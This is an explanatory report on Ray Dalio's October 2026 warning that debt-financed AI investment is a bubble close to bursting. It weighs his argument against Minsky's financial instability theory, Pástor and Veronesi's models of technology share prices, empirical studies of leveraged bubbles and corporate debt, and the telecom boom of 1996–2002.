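# Debt financing of the AI buildout and Ray Dalio's October 2026 bubble warning

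## What Dalio said about AI debt

AI debt is money that companies borrow to pay for data centres, chips and power for artificial intelligence. Technology companies have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and debt pays for a growing share of it, according to Prokerala's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. On 7 October 2026 Ray Dalio, the American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, told a business conference in Singapore that AI was a "classic bubble" and close to bursting, because debt was growing while interest rates rose. Commentators, including the Czech business daily E15, extended the warning. E15 added that the debt could pass losses on to banks and private credit funds.

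Dalio's remarks in Singapore bear mostly on whether shares in AI companies are overpriced. People who repeat his warning often merge that question with whether the companies that borrowed can repay their debt and whether a default would hurt lenders outside the AI business. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A company's share price can halve while it keeps paying interest on time, and a borrower can default while hurting only a few funds that knew the risk.

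### How companies raise money

A company can pay for a new data centre from its cash flow, which is what the existing business brings in after running costs. It can also sell new shares, which give the buyers part of the company and a claim on future profits but no promise of repayment, or it can borrow. Borrowing leaves the owners with all of the profit, but the company must pay interest and repay the loan whether or not the data centre earns anything. A company that misjudges demand is left with a disappointing building, and if it borrowed, it still owes the money too. Lenders also influence how fast data centres are built. Brill (2026), who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit "may determine the pace of the AI revolution".

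Large companies do much of their borrowing by selling bonds. A bond is a tradable promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. If a bond will pay $1,050 in a year, someone who buys it for $1,000 earns 5%. If the price drops to $980, the next buyer earns about 7.1%, so yields rise when prices fall. The company owes $1,050 either way. Higher yields raise its borrowing costs only when it borrows again, whether to build more or to refinance, which means repaying an old loan with a new one at current interest rates.

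The spread is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond of the same maturity. If the government pays 4% and the company pays 5%, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. A company's borrowing can become more expensive either because rates have risen for everyone, including the government, or because lenders have grown warier of that company. Dalio spoke about interest rates in general and did not discuss spreads.

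Companies can also borrow from a bank or a private credit fund. A bank lends mostly depositors' money, which many of them can withdraw at any time, so regulators supervise banks closely. A private credit fund lends its investors' money directly to companies. The investors take the loss if a borrower fails, and they can usually withdraw their remaining money only slowly, which protects the fund from the equivalent of a bank run. Semafor reported that many individuals had tried to cash out of private credit funds because the funds had lent heavily to software companies, whose business AI may damage. Jenny Johnson, chief executive of the asset manager Franklin Templeton, called this an overreaction and said that late payments had not increased in her firm's $100 billion of private credit. Those investors were worried about loans to companies that AI may harm rather than loans to build AI.

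### The argument in Singapore

Dalio spoke on a panel at the Forbes Global CEO Conference. The fullest account comes from Tan (2026), in *Ray Dalio warns AI bubble may burst amid debt and rising rates*, written for Singapore's Business Times. His argument has five steps:

1. The AI boom is concentrated in a small part of the market, and it runs increasingly on debt.
2. The supply of borrowing puts pressure on interest rates to go much higher.
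3. At some point the higher rates start to have an effect.
4. At that point the bubble begins to burst.
5. Markets have not reached that point, but they are "close to that".

It is unclear whose debt Dalio meant in the opening step. In Tan's account, investors take on debt to keep investing in AI. IANS describes a large amount of debt being raised to fund AI investment, which most readers will take to mean borrowing by the technology companies themselves. The two kinds of borrowing carry different risks. An investor who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them quickly when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. A company that sold a ten-year bond to build a data centre faces no such immediate pressure when its shares fall. Its risk is that it can't pay the interest or repay the bond when due. Both kinds of borrowing can grow at once, and Dalio may well have meant both.

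The second step rests on ordinary supply and demand. Lenders have limited money to lend, so when more borrowers want it, some have to offer a higher rate. Two days before the panel, GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, described government borrowing, the AI build-out and energy systems as competing for the same pool of long-term capital. On this view, AI companies could face higher rates because of government deficits, even if lenders trusted them as much as before. Rates can also rise for reasons other than heavy borrowing. AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the multi-decade highs in borrowing costs to higher energy prices and bouts of selling in the bond market. Dalio's chain would still work if rates rose for those reasons, but the rise would then be more a source of trouble for AI debt than a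 result of it.

Dalio was less specific about the third and fourth steps. He said that rising rates had not "yet had a negative effect on other things", as AsiaOne quotes him, and that the bubble would start to burst once they did. This defines the turning point by its result, and he named no level of interest rates at which the trouble would start, no date, and no figure for the debt. An investor who watched rates climb by another percentage point could not tell from his remarks whether the danger point had passed. His word "close" is consistent with share prices falling next month or rising for two more years before the burst.

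This makes the forecast nearly impossible to test, but anyone can test the reasoning behind it by checking how much AI companies have borrowed, whether their borrowing costs have risen, and whether the increase is large enough to change what they build.

### Wealth, money and the pressure to sell

Much of what Dalio said in Singapore was about the difference between money and wealth. In Tan's summary, money is a claim on goods and services, while wealth is the capacity to produce, or the productive output itself. Shares are wealth in this sense, but they can't be used to pay bills. "Everybody says 'I'm worth a billion dollars' but OK, try to spend that," he told the conference.

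Dalio had explained the idea at more length in an episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that aired on 30 July. Suppose a company raises $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its founder may now be a billionaire on paper, but only $50 million has changed hands. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, quotes him as saying that "almost nothing" is easier to produce than stock. The valuation holds as long as few owners want to sell, but when many need cash at once, they have to accept what buyers will pay.

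Debt makes this worse. In an example from the same podcast, an investor owns a $100 share in an AI company and borrows $50 from a bank against it. Then investors everywhere need cash to pay other debts, perhaps because of a war. They all sell, and the share drops to $25. Even after selling, the investor is $25 short of repaying the bank. Lichtenberg credits the example to Dalio, but in the transcript in 董's *达利欧重大判断*, a Chinese-language article on the interview, the host, Steven Bartlett, puts it to Dalio. Dalio describes the same process in that transcript. Rising prices give people more collateral, so they can borrow and buy more, and falling prices reverse the process. People who have lost money then spend less, which cuts other people's incomes, and a recession usually follows.

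Higher interest rates can start the selling because borrowers need more cash to service their debts. So can a wealth tax, which Dalio raised again in Singapore. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. Someone with $1 billion in shares and little else would owe $50 million and would have to sell shares to pay it. On the podcast, Dalio added that a large number of new shares can have the same effect, because buyers have only a limited supply of money to absorb them. He also said that a friend who runs an AI company expected a downturn and was raising hundreds of millions of dollars to buy weaker competitors when it came.

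None of these triggers requires an AI company to miss a payment. In Dalio's mechanism, share prices fall because shareholders need cash, which could happen while the data centres are full and profitable. The bank in Bartlett's example could lose money, but on a loan against shares, whereas E15's concern is loans for data centres. A crash in share prices would still affect the companies that borrowed, because it would make selling new shares a less attractive way to raise money and leave them more reliant on cash flow and debt.

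Dalio is not sceptical about the technology, but he told the Singapore audience that there is a difference between "how terrific a technology is and how terrific an investment is". How good an investment is also depends on its price. On the podcast, he said that electricity, cars and radio changed life in the 1920s as much as their admirers expected, but that investors borrowed to buy the shares and profits could not keep up with what they paid. The internet followed the same pattern. *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq share index rose 86% in 1999 and by October 2002 had lost 77% from its peak. The web still went on to transform daily life.

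Dalio has also explained why sensible companies overspend. In a June interview with Bloomberg, which ThinkAdvisor (2026) carried, he said that nobody can get the amount exactly right, and that a company either spends "a ton of money" to capture its share of the market or spends too little and loses it. Companies may therefore each act reasonably and together build more than customers will pay for.

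### What others said that week

Dalio shared the stage with Johnson of Franklin Templeton, with Dilhan Pillay, who runs the Singapore state investor Temasek, and with Chartsiri Sophonpanich, president of Bangkok Bank. Pillay's view overlapped with Dalio's on concentration. He said at the conference that the "phenomenal" amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out, according to CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026).

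*Franklin Templeton CEO Warns AI Debt Is 'Very Complex'* (Puri, 2026), published two days after the panel, reports Johnson's concern that companies keep some of their borrowing off their balance sheets and that suppliers lend to their own customers. Both practices make it harder to see who owes what. A brief item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *富兰克林邓普顿：大型科技公司发行短债为AI域提供了投资机会* (2026), reports that she still saw an opportunity in the short-term debt of large technology companies because their cash flow and balance sheets are strong, while holders of long-term bonds run the risk that the technology moves on. Johnson's firm sells funds that buy debt, so she has a commercial interest. Even so, her distinction is useful, and Dalio's argument lacks it, because a lender can think AI shares are absurdly expensive and still expect Microsoft or Alphabet to repay a two-year loan.

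Temasek's chief investment officer, Rohit Sipahimalani, named a different trigger at another Singapore event the same day. AsiaOne quotes him saying that the biggest risk to the market was "the AI narrative", which could unwind over safety problems, regulation, or customers who see too little return on their spending in 2027. Dalio sees the danger in the cost of borrowing, while Sipahimalani sees it in the value of the product, which lower interest rates would do little to improve.

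Some analysts deny that there is a bubble. Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, argues that AI models already drive real economic activity and that the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta are cheap relative to their own history. *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), BNN Bloomberg's copy of the Reuters story, opens with his view. "Cheap" here means a low price for each dollar of profit, so the argument depends on whether the profits are sustainable. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs, whom Lichtenberg quotes, saw no valuation bubble in technology in August but thought there "may be an earnings bubble". If chipmakers earn record profits because their customers are overbuilding, their shares can look cheap until the orders stop.

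### Whether debt was always the point

Dalio talked about debt in each of his main 2026 warnings, but not always the same debtor's. At another Forbes event, in New York on 3 June, he said that debt had passed a "point of no return". The interview summary in *AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio* (2026) makes clear that this debt was a separate matter from the AI bubble, and *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also treats them as two crises. In the interview, Dalio discussed AI as an example of how great technologies produce bubbles. Also in June, he wrote on X that the United States was "on the brink", citing widening deficits and falling demand for its government bonds.

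In July, Dalio talked about borrowing by investors. He worried about unsophisticated people who make leveraged bets, including through funds that use borrowed money to magnify the stock market's daily moves. "It's more like they're crapshooting," he said. He expected rising interest rates and new shares to prick the bubble.

In a September video for the World Economic Forum, Dalio came closer to the Singapore argument. He said people over-invest in a great new technology "and they create debt", and that the process ends in a bust. Pringle's report includes no figures from him and no named borrowers. In October, he described for the first time a single sequence in which the supply of debt raised for AI puts pressure on interest rates and the bubble bursts. He also repeated his older theme of owners who must sell to raise cash.

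Dalio's October warning combines two arguments that he had mostly kept separate. He has long warned about investors' leverage and forced selling, and in fair detail. His argument about borrowing to build AI, which E15 and others built on, is newer and much less detailed.

### His record

Dalio's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on 2008. Bridgewater gained 9.5% that year while the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, lost almost 40%. Bartlett introduced him as one of the few fund managers who saw the financial crisis coming, and Dalio agreed. A good year for a fund is decent evidence that its founder understood the risks of the time, but weak evidence that he can predict when a boom will end.

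Dalio's warnings about AI go back at least a year. In November 2025 he named tighter monetary policy and wealth taxes as possible triggers for a fall, and Fortune reported his remarks alongside a record $1.2 trillion in margin debt, which is money that investors borrow from their brokers to buy securities. A day later Fortune (2025) reported his advice not to sell merely because there was a bubble, though he expected poor returns over the following ten years. In January 2026 he placed AI in "the early stages of a bubble" (Bove, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a CNBC interview, no later than early March, in which he put the United States roughly 80% of the way into a bubble like those of 1929 and 2000 (Gill, *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We're 80% Into A Full-Blown 'AI Bubble'*). *I chatted to Ray Dalio's AI doppelgänger* (Pringle, 2025) reports a 75% chance that the bubble would burst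 in 2026, but that figure came from an AI imitation of Dalio.

Share prices kept rising, and the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 both reached record highs in the week of the Singapore panel. By then, anyone who had sold an index fund because of Dalio's warnings in November, January or June had sold too early. But about half of the shares in the Russell 3000, a much broader American index, had fallen at least 20% from their June highs, according to RYT9's *Temasek เตือนกระแสลงทุน AI สะดุด อาจเป็นความเสี่ยงใหญ่สุดต่อตลาดการเงิน*, a Thai report on Sipahimalani's remarks. A few large companies were keeping the indexes high, which is the concentration that Dalio described.

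Dalio did not tell people to sell in November, and he said then that bubbles can keep rising far longer than sceptics expect. His forecast of ten poor years still has nine years to run. Until October, he had mostly described a bubble and left the timing open. "Close to that" was a stronger claim about timing, and his record over the previous year gives little reason to trust it on his authority alone.

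## Theories of how debt and interest rates end a boom

Dalio argued in Singapore that borrowing pushes up interest rates until the higher rates burst the bubble. He did not explain how a rise in rates leads to a crash. Decades earlier, the American economist Hyman Minsky had offered an explanation based on borrowers who owe fixed sums and may not have the cash to pay them. In a rival account, Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi of the University of Chicago argue that shares in a new technology can soar and then collapse without investors having made a mistake, and debt plays no part in their argument.

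### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, describes investment as an exchange of present money for future money. A company borrows today to build something and promises to make payments on set dates, out of profits that it can only estimate. He sorts borrowers into three groups by comparing those promises with their income:

- A **hedge** borrower earns enough to pay the interest and repay the loan on schedule.
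- A **speculative** borrower earns enough to pay the interest but not to repay the loan, so it needs a new loan when the old one falls due.
- A **Ponzi** borrower does not earn enough even to pay the interest. It has to borrow more or sell assets, and it usually depends on those assets rising in price.

The last name comes from the swindler Charles Ponzi, but Minsky's definition does not require fraud. A half-built data centre earns nothing, so an owner who borrows to pay the interest until it opens is a Ponzi borrower, and may still be a good risk if a reliable customer has signed a lease. A company that loses money but raises cash only by selling new shares is not one, because it has promised its shareholders no payments. Banks belong in the speculative group, since they rely on constantly replacing the money they owe. (Minsky's printed text calls them "hedge units", but this looks like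 a slip, because he gives them as an example straight after defining speculative finance.)

Higher interest rates can move a borrower from one group to the next. Suppose a company owes $100 million, must repay it in equal annual instalments over 20 years, and earns $9 million a year after running costs.

| Interest rate | Interest in the first year | Full annual instalment | Type of borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
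| 5% | $5.0 million | $8.0 million | Hedge |
| 7% | $7.0 million | $9.4 million | Speculative |
| 10% | $10.0 million | $11.7 million | Ponzi |

The company stops being a hedge borrower at an interest rate of about 6.4% and becomes a Ponzi borrower above 9%, even though its business has not changed.

With a floating-rate loan, the company pays the higher rate almost at once. If it fixed its rate at 5% for the full 20 years, rising rates can't move it out of the hedge group. Speculative borrowers can't protect themselves for as long, because by definition they have to refinance. Even at 5%, the company becomes speculative if its earnings drop below $8 million, and a Ponzi borrower if they drop below $5 million. Disappointing demand for AI, which Temasek's Rohit Sipahimalani feared more than interest rates, could therefore cause the same trouble even if rates don't change.

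Minsky built two general claims on this classification. The first is that an economy dominated by hedge borrowers tends to be stable, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify disturbances. The second is that long periods of prosperity move an economy from stability to instability, partly because bankers are "merchants of debt" who profit by inventing new kinds of loans and finding people to take them. He called both claims theorems, but the 1992 paper has no proofs, and they are better read as generalisations from financial history.

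Minsky argued that when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation in an economy with many speculative borrowers, those borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose whatever net worth they had. Both groups have to sell assets to raise cash, and asset values are likely to collapse. Dalio expects the supply of debt, rather than a central bank, to push rates up, but the effect on borrowers is the same.

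Minsky's account fits AI only if a large share of the borrowers must refinance soon or pay floating rates. He did not say how large that share must be or how long the process takes. He was also writing about whole economies, so his theory would not predict a general crisis if a group of overstretched AI companies failed while most other borrowers were in the hedge group.

### How leverage forces people to sell

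Leverage makes falling prices much more damaging. Suppose an investor buys an asset for $100, using $60 of borrowed money and $40 of savings. If the asset falls 30%, to $70, the investor still owes $60, so the $40 stake is now worth $10, a loss of 75%. Each 1% fall in the asset's purchase price reduces the stake by 2.5%, because the asset was 2.5 times as large as the stake. Leverage magnifies gains in the same proportion, which is why people borrow to invest. After a 40% fall the stake is gone, and the lender bears any further loss.

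Lenders often try to avoid that loss by capping the debt at some fraction of the asset's value. With a cap of 60%, an investor who owes $60 on an asset now worth $70 is $18 over the limit of $42. To get back under the cap, the investor has to sell $45 of the asset, nearly two-thirds of it, and use the money to repay debt, because each sale also reduces the value that backs the remaining loan. That leaves $15 of debt against $25 of assets. If many investors do this at once, they push the price down again, and some of them break the cap a second time.

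Minsky wrote that borrowers who are short of cash try to "make position by selling out position", meaning that they sell assets to meet their debts. This describes people who borrowed against shares better than companies that borrowed to build data centres, because a data centre is hard to sell quickly or in part.

### Why uncertainty can justify a high price

Pástor and Veronesi start from the price of a share rather than from a loan. A standard formula says that a share is worth

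price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

where the dividend is next year's, r is the annual return that investors demand, and g is the rate at which the dividend will grow for ever. The formula follows from the two ways in which a shareholder earns money. The dividend divided by the price is one part of the return, growth is the other, and together they have to equal r. If investors demand 8% and expect growth of 4%, the dividend has to supply the other 4%, so the price is 25 times the dividend.

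Now suppose the company's growth is uncertain, with 2% and 6% equally likely, so the average is still 4%. The share is worth 16.7 times the dividend if growth is slow and 50 times if it is fast. The average of the two is 33.3, a third more than when growth was certain. The price is higher, even though investors are no more optimistic, because fast growth adds more to the value than slow growth takes away.

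Higher interest rates hurt the uncertain company more. If investors demand 9% instead of 8%, prices change as follows.

| Growth | Price/dividend at r = 8% | Price/dividend at r = 9% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for certain | 25.0 | 20.0 | 20% |
| 2% or 6%, equally likely | 33.3 | 23.8 | 29% |

Much of the uncertain company's value comes from profits far in the future, and a rise in r, the return investors demand, reduces the value of distant profits most. A crash in technology shares after rates rise therefore doesn't prove that the earlier prices were unreasonable. Uncertainty also adds more to the price when r is low. It adds 33% when r is 8%, but only 19% when r is 9%.

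Pástor and Veronesi applied this idea to the internet boom in *Was There A Nasdaq Bubble In The Late 1990s?* (2004, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2006). They built a fuller valuation model to estimate how uncertain investors would have had to be about future growth to justify the Nasdaq's peak prices. They called the required uncertainty "high but plausible". It might also explain why Nasdaq shares were so volatile in those years.

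The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any price, because someone defending a price can always assume a little more uncertainty. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is still 4%, but the price rises to 57 times the dividend. The volatility of the shares provides a partial check, since great uncertainty should also make prices jump around as news arrives. But a speculative mania would have the same effect, so volatility alone can't distinguish the two.

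The calculation also assumes that investors do not demand a higher return for bearing the extra uncertainty. If they raised r from 8% to just over 8.8%, the price of the uncertain company would fall back to 25 times the dividend, erasing the increase due to uncertainty. Keeping r at 8% is reasonable when the technology is a small part of the economy, because investors can own a little of it along with many other things and would barely be hurt if it failed. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, diversifying no longer protects them from its failure.

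### Why shares can fall when a technology succeeds

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models that change in risk. The model has a large "old economy" and a tiny "new economy" that tries out an invention. At first, the invention is equally likely to raise or lower productivity. Switching the whole economy over at once would be too risky, so investors first learn from the new economy's results, which the paper compares to dating before marriage. In the simulated version, investors decide after eight years whether the old economy should adopt the technology permanently.

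They adopt it only if the expected gain is large enough to cover the cost of conversion and the risk of being wrong. With the paper's parameters, the technology has to add about 3.9 percentage points to annual productivity, of which only about 0.6 covers the cost of conversion and the rest compensates for risk. When a technology first appears, it has about a 2% chance of eventually meeting this threshold and being adopted.

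For the few technologies that are eventually adopted across the economy, good news affects the shares of the new economy in two ways. It raises expected profits, which pushes prices up. It also makes adoption more likely, which ties the whole economy more closely to the technology, so investors demand a higher return for holding the shares and prices fall. The first effect is stronger in the early years and the second in the later ones, so prices rise and then fall even though news about the technology is good on average throughout.

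The fall in share prices can be very large. Pástor and Veronesi compare a technology that barely qualifies for adoption at the moment of decision with one that barely fails to. Expected profits are almost the same in both cases, but the paper's formulas and parameters imply that the new economy's shares are worth about 80% less if the technology is adopted. In the paper's 50,000 simulations, the decline during a successful revolution lasted five years on average from peak to bottom, but one in twenty took less than 1.7 years.

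Investors in this model never foresee the fall, because they expect a positive return at every date. Across all inventions, successful and unsuccessful, they earn a fair return. The rise and fall appears only when a historian looks back at only the technologies that succeeded. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, nobody could know that a bubble was "close" to bursting, which contradicts Dalio more directly than anything in the model about prices.

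Pástor and Veronesi's best evidence concerns beta, which measures how far a group of shares tends to move when the wider market moves by 1%. If a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy, the beta of its shares should rise. The Nasdaq's beta doubled between 1997 and 2002. The beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, though the estimates are rough. Theories based on investors' psychology usually do not predict such a rise, but Pástor and Veronesi accept that psychology could be part of the explanation.

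The 2009 model omits much that matters for AI debt. Its new economy is negligibly small, so the model has no implications for how much people invest. Pástor and Veronesi say it can't explain why companies in the 1990s laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that went unused. No company in the model can default. The risk-free interest rate is set at zero for simplicity, so the return that investors demand rises only because shares become riskier. A general rise in interest rates, which is what Dalio had in mind, would lower prices through the same formula, but Pástor and Veronesi did not design the model to study one.

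### Applying the theory to AI

The rational explanation for AI share prices is now respectable. FARFE, a foundation of finance scholars, gave the 2009 paper a $75,000 award and wrote in its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* that the pattern "may be emerging again" in AI shares.

Pástor spoke in Prague the day before Dalio's panel. The Czech National Bank's *New Challenges in Central Banking Conference* (2026) lists him as the keynote speaker on 6 October but gives no title for the lecture. Dominik Stroukal described the talk eight days later in an E15 column, *AI firmy jsou ziskové. Skutečné riziko se skrývá v dluhu*. According to Stroukal, Pástor said that high share prices may be a rational response to enormous uncertainty about future productivity growth. This applies the argument of Pástor's earlier papers to AI.

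It is less clear whether Pástor also warned about debt. E15 advertised the column by saying that he warns mainly about debt and hidden risks, but the column's summary links his name only to the argument about share prices. The summary says separately that AI investment increasingly relies on debt, which could hurt banks and credit funds. The debt warning is probably Stroukal's own, since it does not follow from Pástor's published work on technology shares. It would be a mistake to cite the Prague lecture as support for Dalio, or as a denial that AI debt is dangerous.

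Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), economists at the European Central Bank, use the same theory to reach a gloomier conclusion in *The AI boom*. They compare the theory with the behavioural view, in which overconfident investors bid prices above what a company is worth and prices fall when confidence fades. They note that American share prices are close to a record relative to the previous ten years' earnings. Their main argument is that a correction is likely whichever theory is right. They add that nobody can know when it will come, and that AI shares could still be worth more afterwards than they are today.

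The behavioural half of that argument is straightforward, but the 2009 model does not fully support the rational half. Prices in the model fall when a technology turns out to be one of the rare successes, and investors account for that chance all along. To predict a fall in AI shares from the model, someone would need to know more than other investors about how widely the economy will adopt AI. The history of railways and the internet does not provide that knowledge, since people remember those technologies because they succeeded.

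Other economists are divided, or have changed their minds. Owen Lamont of the fund manager Acadian said in January that AI was not yet a bubble. By November he put the chance that it was one at 70%, partly because sophisticated investors were getting out of shares, according to *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation recorded that month, Krugman (2026) called himself "surprisingly uncertain". Jared Bernstein told him that AI was "probably a bubble" and also likely to raise productivity significantly. Bernstein's two statements are compatible under Dalio's distinction between a good technology and a good investment.

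### Whether the two theories conflict

Minsky and the Chicago economists mostly answer different questions. Pástor and Veronesi explain why a share price might be high and why it might later fall. Minsky explains what happens to people who owe money when their income or the value of their assets drops. The two theories are compatible, since the owners of expensive shares can borrow too much even when the price is rational. Borrowing then multiplies their loss if the price falls. In the valuation example above, a rise of one percentage point in r cost the shareholders of the uncertain company 29%. Investors who had bought those shares with 60% borrowed money would have lost 71% of their own money, although the price was reasonable both before and after.

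Uncertainty about a company's value also helps shareholders and hurts lenders. Suppose a company owes $60 and will certainly be worth $100 when the debt falls due. The lender gets $60 and the shareholders keep $40. Now suppose the company is equally likely to be worth $150 or $50, which still averages $100. The lender gets $60 in the good case and $50 in the bad one, an average of $55, while the shareholders get $90 or nothing, an average of $45. The uncertainty has moved an average of $5 from the lender to the shareholders. If Pástor is right that AI shares are expensive because the future of AI is so uncertain, lenders have more reason to worry, unless the borrower has other income or the interest they charge makes up for the risk.

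The theories disagree about warning signs. In Minsky's theory, the danger builds visibly as a growing share of borrowers come to depend on refinancing, although this doesn't show when a crisis will happen. In Pástor and Veronesi's, the fall in prices surprises everyone. Both could be right about AI, because an analyst might be unable to predict when the shares will fall but still be able to work out from a company's accounts and loan contracts whether it could survive the fall.

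A fall in share prices can hurt borrowers even if none of them has pledged shares as collateral. Minsky explained this using the idea, which he took from the economists Michał Kalecki, S. Jay Levy and David Levy, that investment spending creates profits. In the simplest version, workers spend all their wages and the owners of companies save all their profits. When workers buy things, companies as a group get back all the wages they paid, and the rest of their revenue, from selling one another new buildings and machines, is profit. Total profits therefore equal total investment. A government deficit adds to them. The assumptions are crude, but they imply that companies can pay their debts today partly because other companies are still building.

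The AI industry has a version of this problem. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, supports revenue in construction and at makers of chips, memory, networking gear and power equipment. The paper lists data-centre loans and circular dealings between suppliers and their customers among the possible channels of harm in an AI bust, and does not regard household debt as the main danger. If a fall in share prices led the hyperscalers to build less, some of their suppliers would lose the income they had borrowed against. A supplier that was in Minsky's hedge group during the boom could then become a speculative borrower without taking on more debt.

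Selling can also spread without debt. Andersson and colleagues describe how investors who withdraw money from a fund force it to sell its holdings, which lowers prices and frightens more investors into leaving. They consider this most dangerous if it coincides with wider market trouble. Minsky thought government deficits had made a collapse like that of 1929–33 much less likely, because they prop up profits when investment falls. The ECB economists warn that policymakers now have markedly less room to cut interest rates or use public money than they had after the dot-com crash.

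## What earlier investment booms show

Minsky's theory implies that a bubble does more harm when people borrow heavily while it grows. The economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested this idea in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), using about 140 years of records from 17 advanced economies. They concluded that fast credit growth is what makes some bubbles dangerous. Economists still dispute whether business debt is as harmful as household debt. The closest precedent for the AI buildout, the American telecom boom of 1996 to 2002, ended in record bond defaults but did not bring down a major US bank.

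### Bubbles with and without a credit boom

*Leveraged Bubbles* counts a rise in share or house prices as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices climb more than one standard deviation above their trend in that country, then fall by more than 15% within three years. The standard deviation measures how far prices usually stray from the trend. The study measures how much harm follows when a boom ends badly. It can't be used to work out how often that happens, because it doesn't count booms without such a fall.

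Jordà, Schularick and Taylor compared recessions that followed bubbles with other recessions. They split the bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than average beforehand, and tracked output per person for several years after the economy peaked. Recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when a bubble had come with a credit boom, and housing bubbles with fast credit growth did the most damage. They called share bubbles "relatively benign" in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), a short summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

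AI is hard to place in this scheme because the study measures bank lending to the whole economy, including mortgages but not bonds or loans from private credit funds. A share bubble could therefore qualify as "leveraged" because households were borrowing to buy homes, while an AI boom financed by bonds might not.

In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) looked for warning signs of financial crises. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022). A country was in their "red zone" for business if, over the previous three years, lending to non-financial businesses had grown faster than in four-fifths of the sample and share returns were in the top third. In the red zone, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with roughly 7% in normal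 times. The odds were about the same in a similar red zone for households, based on their debts and house prices.

This is the best statistical support for Dalio's worry, since it concerns business debt and share prices rising together. But the test covers all business debt in a country, so technology companies could borrow hundreds of billions of dollars without pushing the United States into the red zone if other companies were borrowing little. Even a country in the red zone has only a 40% chance of a crisis over the following three years.

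### Whether business debt is as harmful as household debt

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, who wrote *Leveraged Bubbles*, later helped build a long record of business debt that includes bonds. In *Zombies at Large?*, Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues (2021) used it to study about 150 business cycles in the same 17 countries. They found that the growth of business debt during an expansion barely predicted how bad the next recession would be. This held even for the worst recessions, and whether or not a financial crisis occurred. Booms in household debt did lead to worse recessions.

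Their explanation is that business debt is easier to clear away. When a company owes more than it can pay, its owners and lenders can both gain by agreeing to reduce the debt. If they can't agree, the company closes and someone else can use its buildings and machines. Households with too much mortgage debt spend years paying it down and buy less in the meantime. But in countries where renegotiating business debt is slow and expensive, recovery from a business debt boom could be as sluggish as after a household one, partly because banks kept lending to insolvent "zombie" companies to avoid admitting losses.

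*Corporate Debt, Boom-Bust Cycles, and Financial Crises* (Ivashina, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion, using data on 114 economies between 1940 and 2014. Corporate debt accounted for two-thirds of credit expansions and three-quarters of the loans that went bad in downturns. Its growth predicted crises even after allowing for household debt, and recoveries were slower when a crisis followed a corporate debt boom.

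The choice of countries may explain some of the disagreement. Many of the 114 economies in the larger sample have weaker bankruptcy systems than the 17 rich ones, and *Zombies at Large?*, the more reassuring study, also found lasting harm where debt was hard to restructure. American companies can keep operating while they renegotiate with creditors under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, so that study is probably the better guide to the United States. But lenders can still lose most of their money when a quick bankruptcy prevents lasting harm to the economy.

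Ivashina and colleagues also found a stronger link between company borrowing and later crises when the collateral was pro-cyclical, meaning its value rises in good times and falls in bad ones. AI chips would probably fit that description, because a drop in demand for AI would reduce both a borrower's income and the resale value of its chips.

### How telecom companies borrowed

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion over the next five years, mostly with borrowed money, according to Quartz (2026). IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts their spending on fibre-optic cable at more than $100 billion between 1998 and 2000. Greenspan (2002) said in *International Financial Risk Management*, a speech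 he gave as Federal Reserve chairman, that telecom companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion from 1998 to 2001. European companies also spent heavily on licences for a new generation of mobile phones.

According to Greenspan, so many lenders had thought this prudent because the borrowers' shares were valuable enough that the companies could, if necessary, sell new ones to repay their loans. The share bubble therefore made the debt look safer than it was. When telecom shares collapsed, the companies could no longer raise money this way just as they needed it, and many went bankrupt. A lender who relies on a borrower's share price faces the same risk today, even if the loan contract doesn't mention shares.

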